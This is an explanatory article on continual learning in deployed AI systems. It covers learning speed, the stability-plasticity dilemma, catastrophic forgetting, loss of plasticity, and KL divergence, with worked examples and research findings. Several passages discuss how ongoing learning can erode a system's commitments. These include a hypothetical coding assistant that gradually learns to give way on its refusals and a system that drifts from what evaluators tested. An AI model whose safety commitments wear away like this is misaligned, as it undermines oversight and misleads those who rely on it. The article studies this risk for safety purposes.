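# Learning speed and stability in adaptive AI systems: why fast learning can turn an agent into a different agent

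## How a deployed AI system goes on learning, and what its speed means

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour keeps changing after people have started to use it. Most chatbots and coding assistants fit that description only loosely, because their models change only when developers replace them every few months. Many researchers and a few companies want a system that gets better at its work by doing it, as a new employee does. Such a system must change to improve, and the changes may spread further than anyone intended. It may lose old abilities, or start to behave differently on matters unrelated to its new experience. If that goes far enough, people who tested the system or built their work around it may in effect be dealing with a different agent (an agent is a system that pursues tasks by choosing actions). To discuss whether fast learning makes this more likely, we first need to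 establish which part of the system learns and what "fast" refers to.

### Weights and training steps

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI systems, consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A large model has many billions of weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully. *Teaching AI to learn*, by the news site Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights.

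In one training step, a program runs the model on some examples and measures how far the outputs fall short of what the developers want. It then works out, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise if that weight went up a little. This slope is the gradient. The program moves every weight a short way against its own gradient:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

Suppose a weight is 0.80 and its gradient is 2. One training step lowers the weight to 0.78 if the learning rate is 0.01, and to 0.60 if the learning rate is 0.1. Training repeats this step many times, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

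A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, such as legal contracts or good replies to customers. It uses the same arithmetic on different examples. In reinforcement learning, the system acts without an example answer to copy, a person or a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more probable. Developers use a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in large batches before release, to teach a chatbot to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as Transformer points out.

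### Frozen systems and systems that learn in use

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual process for a language model, in which developers train it, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. Freezing means that the weights no longer change, so the model in use is the one that evaluators tested. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant called CodeBot. If CodeBot is frozen, the developer collects feedback over months of use, then trains, tests and releases a second version. If CodeBot instead learns during deployment, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, and after six months they differ from the weights that evaluators tested.

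Continual learning is learning in which a system undergoes lasting updates while it is in use. Usage varies. The Initiative keeps the term for changes to the weights and leaves out stored memories, whereas Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, also count memory features and learning from text within a conversation. The wider usage suits a question about behaviour better, since a user sees what a system does and seldom knows which part of it produced the change. Several parts can change:

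- The weights. Developers can retrain all of them, or freeze them and train a small set of extra weights on top. The best-known method of this second kind is low-rank adaptation.
- The context, meaning the text that the model has before it while it works. A few examples placed there can teach it a new notation or style, but the lesson normally disappears when the session ends.
- Memory: notes, documents and summaries of past sessions, stored outside the model, which software puts back into the context later.
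- The code and standing instructions that run the model, which belong to its harness (everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, memory and tools included). Some agents rewrite their own prompts.
- The tools, such as a search engine or a program that an agent has written for its own later use.

These parts differ in how easily someone can undo a change. Anyone who finds a harmful document in a system's memory can delete it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful habit from the weights. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but that also discards everything useful the system has learned since.

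Companies have practical reasons to freeze a deployed model's weights. If every user's feedback changed the weights, hostile users could quickly teach the model to be racist, as Transformer observes. Freezing also saves money, because a company can serve many users at once from a single set of weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that separate weights for each user would lose that saving.

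The argument for letting a deployed AI system keep learning is that the world changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, accept that some systems have nothing left to learn, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game. They argue that other systems fall behind if they stop learning. A system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. Seasons, markets and hardware change regardless of what the system does. Situations arise that were not in any training data. The people in charge may also revise what they want from the system, so some changes in its goals are deliberate.

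### Three meanings of learning speed

"Fast learning" can refer to three different quantities.

The learning rate is the number in the formula above that scales how far one training step moves the weights. It is a setting in the training program, and outsiders rarely know its value.

The update frequency is how often a changed version of the system goes into use. If a developer runs a million training steps in private but releases the result once a year, the update frequency is once a year. Frozen and continually learning systems therefore differ in degree. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a company releasing a new model every 50 days, each inheriting its predecessor's notes, and then shortens the gap to a day or an hour. The essay argues that at that point the practice is no different from continual learning. The frequency can also vary within one system. *Are We in a Continual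 Learning Overhang?* gives a detailed description of Hope, an experimental design that Google researchers built as a chain of blocks of weights. Some blocks update after short stretches of text and others after long ones, so quick learning in one block need not disturb slow learning in another.

Behavioural change per unit of time is how much the system's outputs on a fixed set of inputs differ after a given period. To measure it, a tester might put the same thousand questions to the system in January and in June and count the answers that differ in substance. This is the broadest sense of learning speed and the one that matters most to a user. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions, though. If the test includes no requests for malware, the count won't show whether the system has begun to write it.

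The three do not always match. For example, two systems might each have a single weight and a gradient that always has size 1. System A's developer takes one tiny training step every hour and deploys the result immediately, while System B's developer takes one large step a year.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 5 |
| Updates in a year | 8,760 | 1 |
| Distance the weight moves in a year if all steps point the same way | 8.76 | 5 |
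| Typical distance if each step points up or down at random | about 0.09 | 5 |

System A is thousands of times faster if speed means update frequency, but System B is faster if it means learning rate. Which of them ends the year further from where it started depends on whether the hourly steps add up or cancel out, which neither number measures. The steps add up when the data keeps pushing in one direction, for instance when users reliably reward flattery. The distance the weights move also doesn't show how much behaviour has changed, because a weight can change a lot without altering any answer on the test, or change slightly and alter many.

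A system can change its behaviour quickly even with a learning rate of zero. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a stored note that a company prefers to communicate in German. Once that note is in memory, every later reply may be in German, without any change to the model's weights.

### How far deployed systems learn as of late 2026

The large language models that most people use still have frozen weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that memory features are already widely used, while changing the weights after release is still a research topic. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a 2026 newsletter from Gradient Flow, says that a system is often no better on its five-hundredth day than on its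 first, but adds that continual learning is "arriving in pieces". All of these accounts come with a reservation, because developers disclose little about how often they update their models and outsiders mostly have to infer it from announcements.

The exceptions are narrower systems with plentiful feedback. Behdin and colleagues find that most deployed reinforcement learning systems are trained first and then fixed, but they examine two that keep learning. One is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrained it on users' reactions every one and a half to two hours. During this work, the system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor later applied the method to a larger coding model,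 Composer, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. The other system is the program that the ride-hailing company Lyft has used since 2021 to match drivers with passengers. It updates its estimates of what each match is worth as results come in, and it brought the company more than $30 million in additional annual revenue. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive live trials before deploying it everywhere.

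In industry, the evidence so far comes from studies on recorded data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch maintenance data, covering 25 product configurations, to test models that must learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

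Learning without changing the weights has advanced faster. The research group Epoch AI had models play the board game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times in a row, encouraging them to take notes and learn from mistakes. In results published in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert human's 20 points out of 21. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the newer Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten playthroughs. A board game is narrow and has a clear score, so it is a weak guide to how much a model would learn in an office. Still, a system with frozen weights can now behave noticeably differently after ten rounds of practice, which was not true of the leading models half a year earlier.

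### The argument that fast learning can produce a different agent

The worry about fast learning can be stated as an argument with three premises. Here, a system's goals are the outcomes its choices tend to favour, and its commitments are the standing rules it follows, such as refusing to write malware or to share one client's data with another.

1. The faster a system learns, the more its behaviour changes per unit of time, including behaviour that the new data was not about.
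2. The system's goals and commitments sit in the same parts that learning changes, so learning can change them too.
3. A system whose goals and commitments change enough is a different agent for those who rely on it.

If all three hold, fast enough learning can turn one agent into another without anyone having decided that it should.

The opening clause of Premise 1 is true by definition if speed is taken in its broadest sense. It makes a claim about the world only if "faster" means a higher learning rate or more frequent updates, and System A shows that neither guarantees much movement. The clause about other behaviour is more contentious. In a toy model, training on one message can change the score of another. Suppose the model has two weights, both 0.5, and scores a message by adding the weights of the features it contains. Message A has both features and scores 1.0, while message B has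 only one and scores 0.5. If a training step on message A alone adds 0.1 to each weight, A rises to 1.2 and B rises to 0.6, though B was never in the data. A message with neither feature stays at zero. To find out how much of a real network's other behaviour changes as B's score did, and how much stays fixed, researchers can train the same model at different rates or update intervals, then test it on tasks unrelated to the training.

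The evidence on premise 2 comes from experiments that train a model on one thing and then examine its values and refusals, and from research on where in a network such dispositions are located. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative states the premise most plainly, writing that there is "no firewall" between weights that make a model safe and weights that make it capable. It also describes a thought experiment in which users push back on CodeBot's refusals, mostly for honest reasons, and the model gradually learns to give way. This shows that such a change could happen, but not how often it does or how large it is. The premise applies differently to a system that learns through memory, because its commitments may be in the weights, or in instructions that the agent cannot edit, while only its notes change.

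Experiments alone cannot settle premise 3, because it depends on what makes an agent the same agent over time and on what people need from a system they rely on. Philosophy of personal identity is relevant, as are the rules regulators use to decide when a changed product needs new approval. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying at the Davos meeting of January 2026 that, with models that keep learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." The mathematics of continual learning, however, suggests a way to regard the agent as unchanged. In the formalism that Behdin and colleagues adopt, an agent is a function from its entire history to its actions, and a learning rule governs how its behaviour develops. On that definition, an agent that has learned a great deal is the same agent with a longer history, however differently it now acts.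 That may not reassure someone who signed a contract because of last year's behaviour, which is why the premise refers to a different agent *for those who rely on it*.

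## Plasticity, stability and catastrophic forgetting

A system that keeps learning needs both plasticity, the ability to acquire new behaviour from experience, and stability, the ability to retain earlier abilities and behaviour as it learns. These two properties work against each other. A system whose weights never change is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while one that changes its behaviour to fit each new example learns immediately but retains little.

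Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, named this problem the stability–plasticity dilemma in 1980. In *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness*, Grossberg (1999) describes it as the problem of how the brain learns "quickly and stably without catastrophically forgetting its past knowledge". People can learn a new friend's face without risk of suddenly forgetting their parents' faces. They can also recount many details of a film after seeing it once, so their memories can't be protected by slow learning. Grossberg's solution, adaptive resonance theory, is a model in which the brain compares each new input with expectations it has learned. If the match is good enough, the brain refines an existing category; otherwise it searches for a better one.

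Forgetting is sometimes useful. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, points out that it is an advantage in learning to move, because the settings that controlled an infant's arms would be useless in an adult's body. Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, cite the food-delivery company GrubHub, which updated a model on new data as it arrived. Customers' tastes changed so quickly that forgetting old patterns was desirable, and training cost 45 times less than retraining from scratch every day. Harun and Kanan add that such forgetting would be unacceptable in most industrial uses.

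### Following a moving target

The dilemma already appears in a system that learns a single number. Suppose a program estimates how long a delivery takes. After each delivery it moves its estimate part of the way towards the time it has just observed:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (observation − old estimate)

The fraction a lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the learning rate. If a is too large, the estimate moves a long way after each delivery and picks up the chance variation between deliveries. A value that is too small makes the estimate fall behind when the true average drifts, for instance because traffic is getting worse.

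Both errors have exact formulas. Let the noise in each observation have a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and let V be the variance that this noise causes in the estimate. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − a of the old estimate and adds a fraction a of fresh noise. Once V has settled, V = (1 − a)²V + a², which gives

V = a / (2 − a)

For the lag, let the true value rise by v per step, and suppose the estimate trails it by L after each update. The target moves on by v, the gap grows to L + v, and the next update closes a fraction a of that gap. In the long run the remaining gap must equal L again, so L = (1 − a)(L + v), or

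L = (1 − a)v / a

The total squared error is V + L². With v = 0.01, three settings compare as follows.

| Learning rate a | Error from noise (V) | Lag (L) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.07 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The fast setting has about six times the error of the middle one, and the slow setting about eighteen times. The best value of a depends on how fast the target moves. If the target moves ten times as fast, the best value rises from about 0.07 to about 0.28. If the target stands still, the smaller a is, the better. A developer usually doesn't know in advance how fast the world will change, and that speed may itself vary. A low learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because an estimate can hardly move from one day to the next and still be out of date.

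The same formula determines how long any one delivery affects the estimate. An observation enters the estimate with weight a, and every later update multiplies that weight by 1 − a. At a = 0.5, the newest observation counts for half of the estimate, but ten steps later its weight is only about 0.0005. At a = 0.07, it starts with a weight of 0.07 and still has a weight of about 0.034 after ten steps, roughly 70 times as much as at a = 0.5.

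### Memory in synapses

Neuroscientists found the same tradeoff between strength and duration in models of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Fusi (2017), in *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory*, traces the discovery to an early-1990s project in which a group led by Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing. Amit and Fusi attributed the problem to an assumption in the theories of the 1980s that a connection's strength could grow without limit. Physical connections have limits, and one estimate gives a biological synapse at most 26 distinguishable strengths.

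In the simplest model of synapses with limited strength, each synapse is either strong or weak. When storing an experience requires a synapse to switch, it does so with probability q. A memory's strength is its signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far its pattern in the synapses stands out from the random traces of other memories. This strength starts out proportional to q and decays exponentially over a time proportional to 1/q. Doubling q therefore makes a new memory twice as strong but roughly halves the time it lasts.

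Adding synapses does not remove the problem. In Fusi's analysis, the lifetime of a memory in fast synapses grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses, so going from a million to a billion makes the memory last 1.5 times as long. In the slowest usable synapses, lifetime grows with the square root of the number, so the same increase makes memories last about 32 times as long, but each memory is barely detectable even when new.

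Giving each synapse more than one speed of change avoids the trade-off between learning quickly and retaining old memories. *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) compares a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The first beaker is small, and its liquid level represents the strength of the connection. An experience adds or removes liquid. The change spreads slowly through narrower and narrower tubes into larger and larger beakers, and their levels also pull the first beaker's level toward their own. The memory lasts until the levels have evened out. With properly tuned sizes, memory lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, and new memories do not have to start out weaker. Google's Hope design applies a related idea to language models by updating some blocks of weights faster than others.

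*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) compares how memories fade in these models. If t is the time since storage, a memory's strength falls roughly as 1/t in earlier models with several speeds, and as 1/√t in Benna and Fusi's model. A hundred time units after storage, the first rule leaves 1% of the strength the memory had after one unit, and the second leaves 10%.

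These results depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that memories are random and unrelated to one another and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. Fusi also notes that memory traces become weaker if experience strengthens synapses more or less often than it weakens them. Within those limits, the models show that the conflict is severe for a memory with a single speed and that a mixture of linked speeds can ease it considerably.

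### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Real lessons are usually related, and an old lesson is most at risk from a new one that resembles it but calls for a different answer. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the damage could be in an artificial neural network. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 3 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of them.

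In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. People forgot the old pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a neural network a similar task, it forgot the old pairs almost completely by the stage at which people still remembered half. Researchers call such a severe loss of earlier abilities through later learning catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. McCloskey and Cohen tried several remedies, including a different learning rate and a larger network, but none reduced the loss to an acceptable level.

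Forgetting can look more complete than it is. Early studies counted an answer as forgotten if any output unit was too far from its correct value. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. According to French's review, networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, so some trace had survived. Later researchers found cases of deeper loss. The difference matters to someone repairing the system, but until it is repaired, users still get wrong answers.

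Some animals may forget in this way too. Researchers trained rats to press a lever when food was due after a fixed delay, first of 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again. The rats took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to change to 8, as if they had kept nothing from the first training. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them rapidly. French considers these results close to what a simple network would produce, but this is his interpretation of the timing data, and nobody examined what had changed in the rats' brains.

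### How a new lesson changes an old answer

Networks forget because different lessons use the same weights. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, calls forgetting a direct consequence of overlap between the patterns of activity that represent different inputs. A linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. If such a model takes one training step on an example b, its output on another example a changes by

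learning rate × error on b × (a·b)

The error is the target for b minus the current output. The dot product a·b measures how much the two examples overlap, and is calculated by multiplying them feature by feature and adding up the products. If they share no features, the dot product is zero and a step on b does not change the output on a. The two messages in the previous section's toy model shared one feature, so training on one raised the score of the other.

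Now take two examples with a conflict. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), so that a·b = 0.6. The weights start at (1, 0), which gives the correct output of 1 on a. The output on b is 0.6, but its target is −1, so the error is −1.6. One training step on b with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to

(1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The output on b is now exactly −1, as intended, but the output on a has unintentionally fallen from 1 to 0.04.

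A more cautious developer might use a learning rate of 0.1. The first step lowers the output on a only to 0.90, but the output falls to 0.37 after ten steps and 0.045 after fifty. Every step moves the weights along the same line, parallel to b, and training keeps changing them until the output on b reaches −1. The weights therefore approach (0.04, −1.28), the same point that one large step reached. In this model, the learning rate determines when the forgetting happens but not how much eventually occurs. Slow learning does give the developer time to notice the decline and stop, but stopping early leaves b only partly learned.

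The model can fit both examples with the weights (1, −2), which give 1 on a and −1 on b. Training on b alone never finds these weights, because it stops at the nearest weights that fit b, regardless of their output on a. If the developer alternates between the two examples, the weights do move towards (1, −2), which is why developers often replay old examples during new training. The weights that fit both examples are 2 units from the starting point, while those that fit only b are 1.6 units away. A limit on the total distance that the weights may move could therefore rule out the solution that preserves the old answer and still allow the one that loses it.

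Overlap also lets a network apply what it has learned to inputs it has never seen. If a and b had called for similar answers, a step on b would have improved the output on a. Several early remedies reduced forgetting by letting only a few units respond to each input, which reduced overlap. But according to French's review, these networks became worse at handling new examples and at telling inputs apart. Broad earlier training works better in some cases. McRae and Hetherington found that if a network first learned from a random sample of a highly regular domain, catastrophic interference disappeared from its later learning in that domain. New examples then mostly fit patterns the network had already learned. Language has many such regularities, so there is some reason to expect less forgetting in large language models than in McCloskey and Cohen's small network, at least when the new material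 resembles the old.

### Forgetting in deep networks

The result that speed affects only the timing of forgetting holds exactly for the linear example but may fail in a deep network. There, the overlap between two examples depends on the weights of the earlier layers, which change during training. A few large steps can therefore lead to different final weights than many small ones. French describes "weight cliffs", regions where even a small change in the weights severely disrupts earlier learning. Experiments are needed to determine how often large models reach such regions and whether a high learning rate makes this more likely.

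Harun and Kanan took a fairly large image classifier that could recognise 1,000 kinds of object and taught it 365 kinds of scene over five training sessions. Each session mixed old images with the new ones to protect the old abilities. Accuracy on the old images still fell steeply at the start of each session, then recovered slowly, never quite reaching its original level. Researchers call this temporary drop the stability gap.

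Harun and Kanan tested two explanations for the gap. One was that the network's very large initial errors on the new classes cause large changes to its weights. The other was that too much of the network is free to change. To test the second, they froze the output units for old classes and let training adjust only a small set of extra weights in the inner layers. The results supported both explanations, and a method that combined the corresponding remedies greatly reduced the gap. These experiments varied the size of the initial errors and how much of the network could change, so they do not isolate the effect of the learning rate. They do show that measuring accuracy only before and after an update can miss a serious failure in between, which people would encounter if the model stayed in use while it trained.

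### Loss of plasticity

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming unable to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gives the most extensive demonstration. It used a long series of small tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats from houses. The network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others before moving on to a new pair. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average and each test covered only the current pair, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning, not that it had forgotten earlier pairs.

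On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, at every learning rate shown, they did little or no better than a linear network, which has no inner layers. With some settings, accuracy was high on the first two tasks and then fell, while with others it rose for a while before falling. The decline was severe across a wide range of settings.

Dohare and colleagues then tested whether loss of plasticity also occurred in other tasks. In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to classify 100 kinds of image, five at a time, and kept access to all the old images. At first, its earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it did worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, networks had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged in a new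 way for each task. Performance fell whether the rearrangement changed every 10,000 examples or every million. Larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

Three changes inside the networks accompanied the decline:

- Many units died. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. If this happens for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero too, and training can no longer change them. In the digit experiment, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks at a learning rate of 0.01.
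- The weights grew steadily larger, which tends to slow later learning.
- The remaining units became more alike, so that a few of them could do the work of a whole layer and the rest contributed little.

These three changes only partly explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units, made the loss worse without noticeably worsening any of the three changes.

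The size of individual weight updates did matter in a related experiment. Dohare and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant-shaped robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. The standard algorithm performed well until the first change in friction, then did worse and worse. With its usual settings, one unusually large gradient could cause a very large weight update. Settings that kept these updates smaller made the failure less severe but did not prevent it.

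The same researchers largely prevented loss of plasticity with continual backpropagation, which replaces a few of the least-used units with new random ones during training. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet pictures, a network trained this way reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, while a new network needed about 125. The method does not address forgetting, however, because it measures a unit's usefulness only on the current data.

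It is less clear how much of this applies to the models people use now. A systematic study of large language models would have cost too much, so the evidence comes from much smaller networks. Dohare and colleagues expect little effect when a model goes through only a few rounds of fine-tuning, but a model that learns continually could go through many more. At Composer's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, it would go through more than 1,700 in a year. Those rounds would resemble one another far more than unrelated pairs of pictures do, so the count alone doesn't show that the model would lose its ability to learn.

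In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) treat forgetting and loss of plasticity as opposing failures, and argue that a continual learner must avoid both within fixed limits on storage and computing. Without such limits, a system can appear stable because it replays everything it has ever seen or keeps a separate model for every task, both of which need more and more resources. A system can also appear stable because it has stopped updating, but then it has given up plasticity. They list ten properties that a long-lived learning agent should have, as a standard for judging future systems. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent has shown all ten, and they report no new experiments on plasticity.

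The two failures are opposites, but one system can have both. Dohare and colleagues also ran the ant robot without changing the task or the floor's friction. Under the standard algorithm, its walking improved for about 3 million time steps, roughly when researchers usually end such experiments, and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. It had forgotten a good way of walking and could no longer learn one.

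## How the learning rate changes which model results

In the linear example of interference, a high and a low learning rate led to the same final weights, so the model lost the old answer either way. A large deep network, by contrast, has many sets of weights that fit the new training data equally well, and the learning rate affects which of them it reaches. Two copies of a model trained at different learning rates can therefore fit the new data equally well but keep different amounts of their earlier ability.

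The evidence comes from fine-tuning, where learning rates are so small that they are easiest to count in millionths. For example, a rate of 0.00001 is 10 millionths.

### Equal training loss, different models

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) ran the most direct test in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on examples of helpful replies, using several learning rates for each model. During training, they recorded each model's training loss (its error on the training examples) and its average score on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. The training data did not teach these subjects, so a falling score meant that the model was losing general ability.

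Rofin and colleagues compared models at the same training loss rather than after the same number of steps, because a model trained at a higher learning rate has usually learned more by a given step. Every fine-tuned model had lost some general ability, and those trained at higher rates had lost more.

The models also differed internally. Each layer of a network turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, and across many texts these numbers vary mainly along certain directions. Rofin and colleagues measured the average angle between the main directions in the original model and those in the fine-tuned one. At equal training loss, models trained at higher learning rates had larger angles, meaning their directions had changed more. Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training.

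These results come from models that were small by current standards, and two models with equal training loss may not be equally good assistants, since one may have memorised more of its examples. Rofin and colleagues therefore do not say how a developer should balance forgetting against performance on new requests.

### Why larger steps disturb more

To explain the difference, Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 training steps of an OLMo model, testing the weights at points partway along each step. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, but the loss fell by less with each further stretch. The gradient gives the slope only at the start of the step, and the slope flattens or reverses further along.

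As a simple example, suppose a step of length s rotates the model by s degrees and lowers the loss by s − s²/2. Suppose also that the slope is the same at every step and that the rotations add up.

| Step length | Fall in loss per step | Steps needed to lower the loss by 5 | Total rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | about 53 | 5.3° |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10° |

The long steps finish the job in a fifth as many steps, but they rotate the model almost twice as far.

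The outcome also depends on the model's sharpness, meaning how steeply its loss curves upwards when its weights change. Sharpness does the most damage when the learning rate is high, because a sharper model has a larger squared term in the formula. If the fall in loss is s − 0.75s², a step of length 1 lowers the loss by only 0.25, so the total rotation doubles to 20°. With steps of length 0.1, the total rotation rises only from 5.3° to 5.4°.

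Rofin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in a model's original training, all at the same learning rate. The later checkpoints were sharper, and each step rotated them further, as a higher learning rate would have done.

Later checkpoints are probably sharper because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a model's original training. In theory, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, beyond which steps become unstable, so lowering the rate allows sharpness to rise further. Rofin and colleagues studied two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers had kept the rate constant for a long time before cutting it. In both, sharpness stayed level until the cut and then rose steeply. Exactly when the rate was cut, SmolLM3 also began to forget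 much more after fine-tuning.

This could explain catastrophic overtraining, an earlier finding that longer pretraining can improve a model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. However, the evidence is a correlation, and one attempt to test the cause failed. Rofin and colleagues trained SmolLM3 for 2,000 more steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. Sharpness changed in nearly the same way in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their substitute training data affected the results. If the link is real, a fine-tuning learning rate that does little harm to one checkpoint could damage a later checkpoint of the same model.

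### KL divergence as a measure of change

Rotation describes changes inside a network. To measure how far its outputs have moved, researchers often use KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the reference model (here the model before fine-tuning) gives an output the probability p, and the fine-tuned model gives it the probability q, then

KL divergence = sum over all outputs of p × ln(p / q)

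where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It becomes large if the new model almost never produces something that the old one produced often.

Suppose a shop's chatbot opens its replies with "Hello", "Hi" or "Hey", and the owner wants it to stop using "Hey". Two fine-tuned versions might behave as follows.

| Greeting | Before fine-tuning | Model X | Model Y |
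|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 40% | 49% | 97% |
| Hi | 40% | 49% | 1% |
| Hey | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.30 | 1.58 |

For Model X, "Hello" and "Hi" each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.49), or about −0.08, and "Hey" contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.02), or about 0.46. Both models avoid "Hey" 98% of the time, so they do equally well on the new task. But Model Y has also nearly stopped saying "Hi", which the task didn't require, and its KL divergence is about five times as large as Model X's. Swapping p and q changes Model Y's figure to 0.78.

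In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. They first trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit with the same parity as the one shown counted as correct (0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4), so many different networks could get a perfect score. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

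Across many training runs at 15 learning rates, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The best measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for 58%, and the best measure of change in the network's internal activity for 55%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated KL divergence using only inputs from the new task, so a developer could monitor it during training without a test for every old ability.

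In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions and solving arithmetic puzzles. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

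Some of the gap may come from mixing tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own correct answers to arithmetic puzzles, its KL divergence was 797 and it lost 25 points on other tasks. When they used general-knowledge questions instead, the divergence was only 39, but the loss was 35 points. A given divergence evidently does not mean the same thing for every task. Even within the general-knowledge task, training on a larger model's answers produced a higher divergence, 48, and a smaller loss, 29 points. A developer can use KL divergence to tell that a model has changed, but not to reliably estimate the damage.

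### Whether training data or training settings cause forgetting

Researchers disagree about why some fine-tuning causes so much forgetting. One explanation is the source of the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary method, a model learns to copy answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, it trains on-policy, meaning it learns from answers that its current version generates.

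Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more likely if the model already gives it sometimes. In the greeting example, it would reward "Hello" and "Hi" alike, which leads towards Model X, while supervised fine-tuning on replies that all begin with "Hello" leads towards Model Y. For answers that are either right or wrong, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the perfect-scoring model with the lowest KL divergence from the starting point. Real neural networks do not generally meet those conditions.

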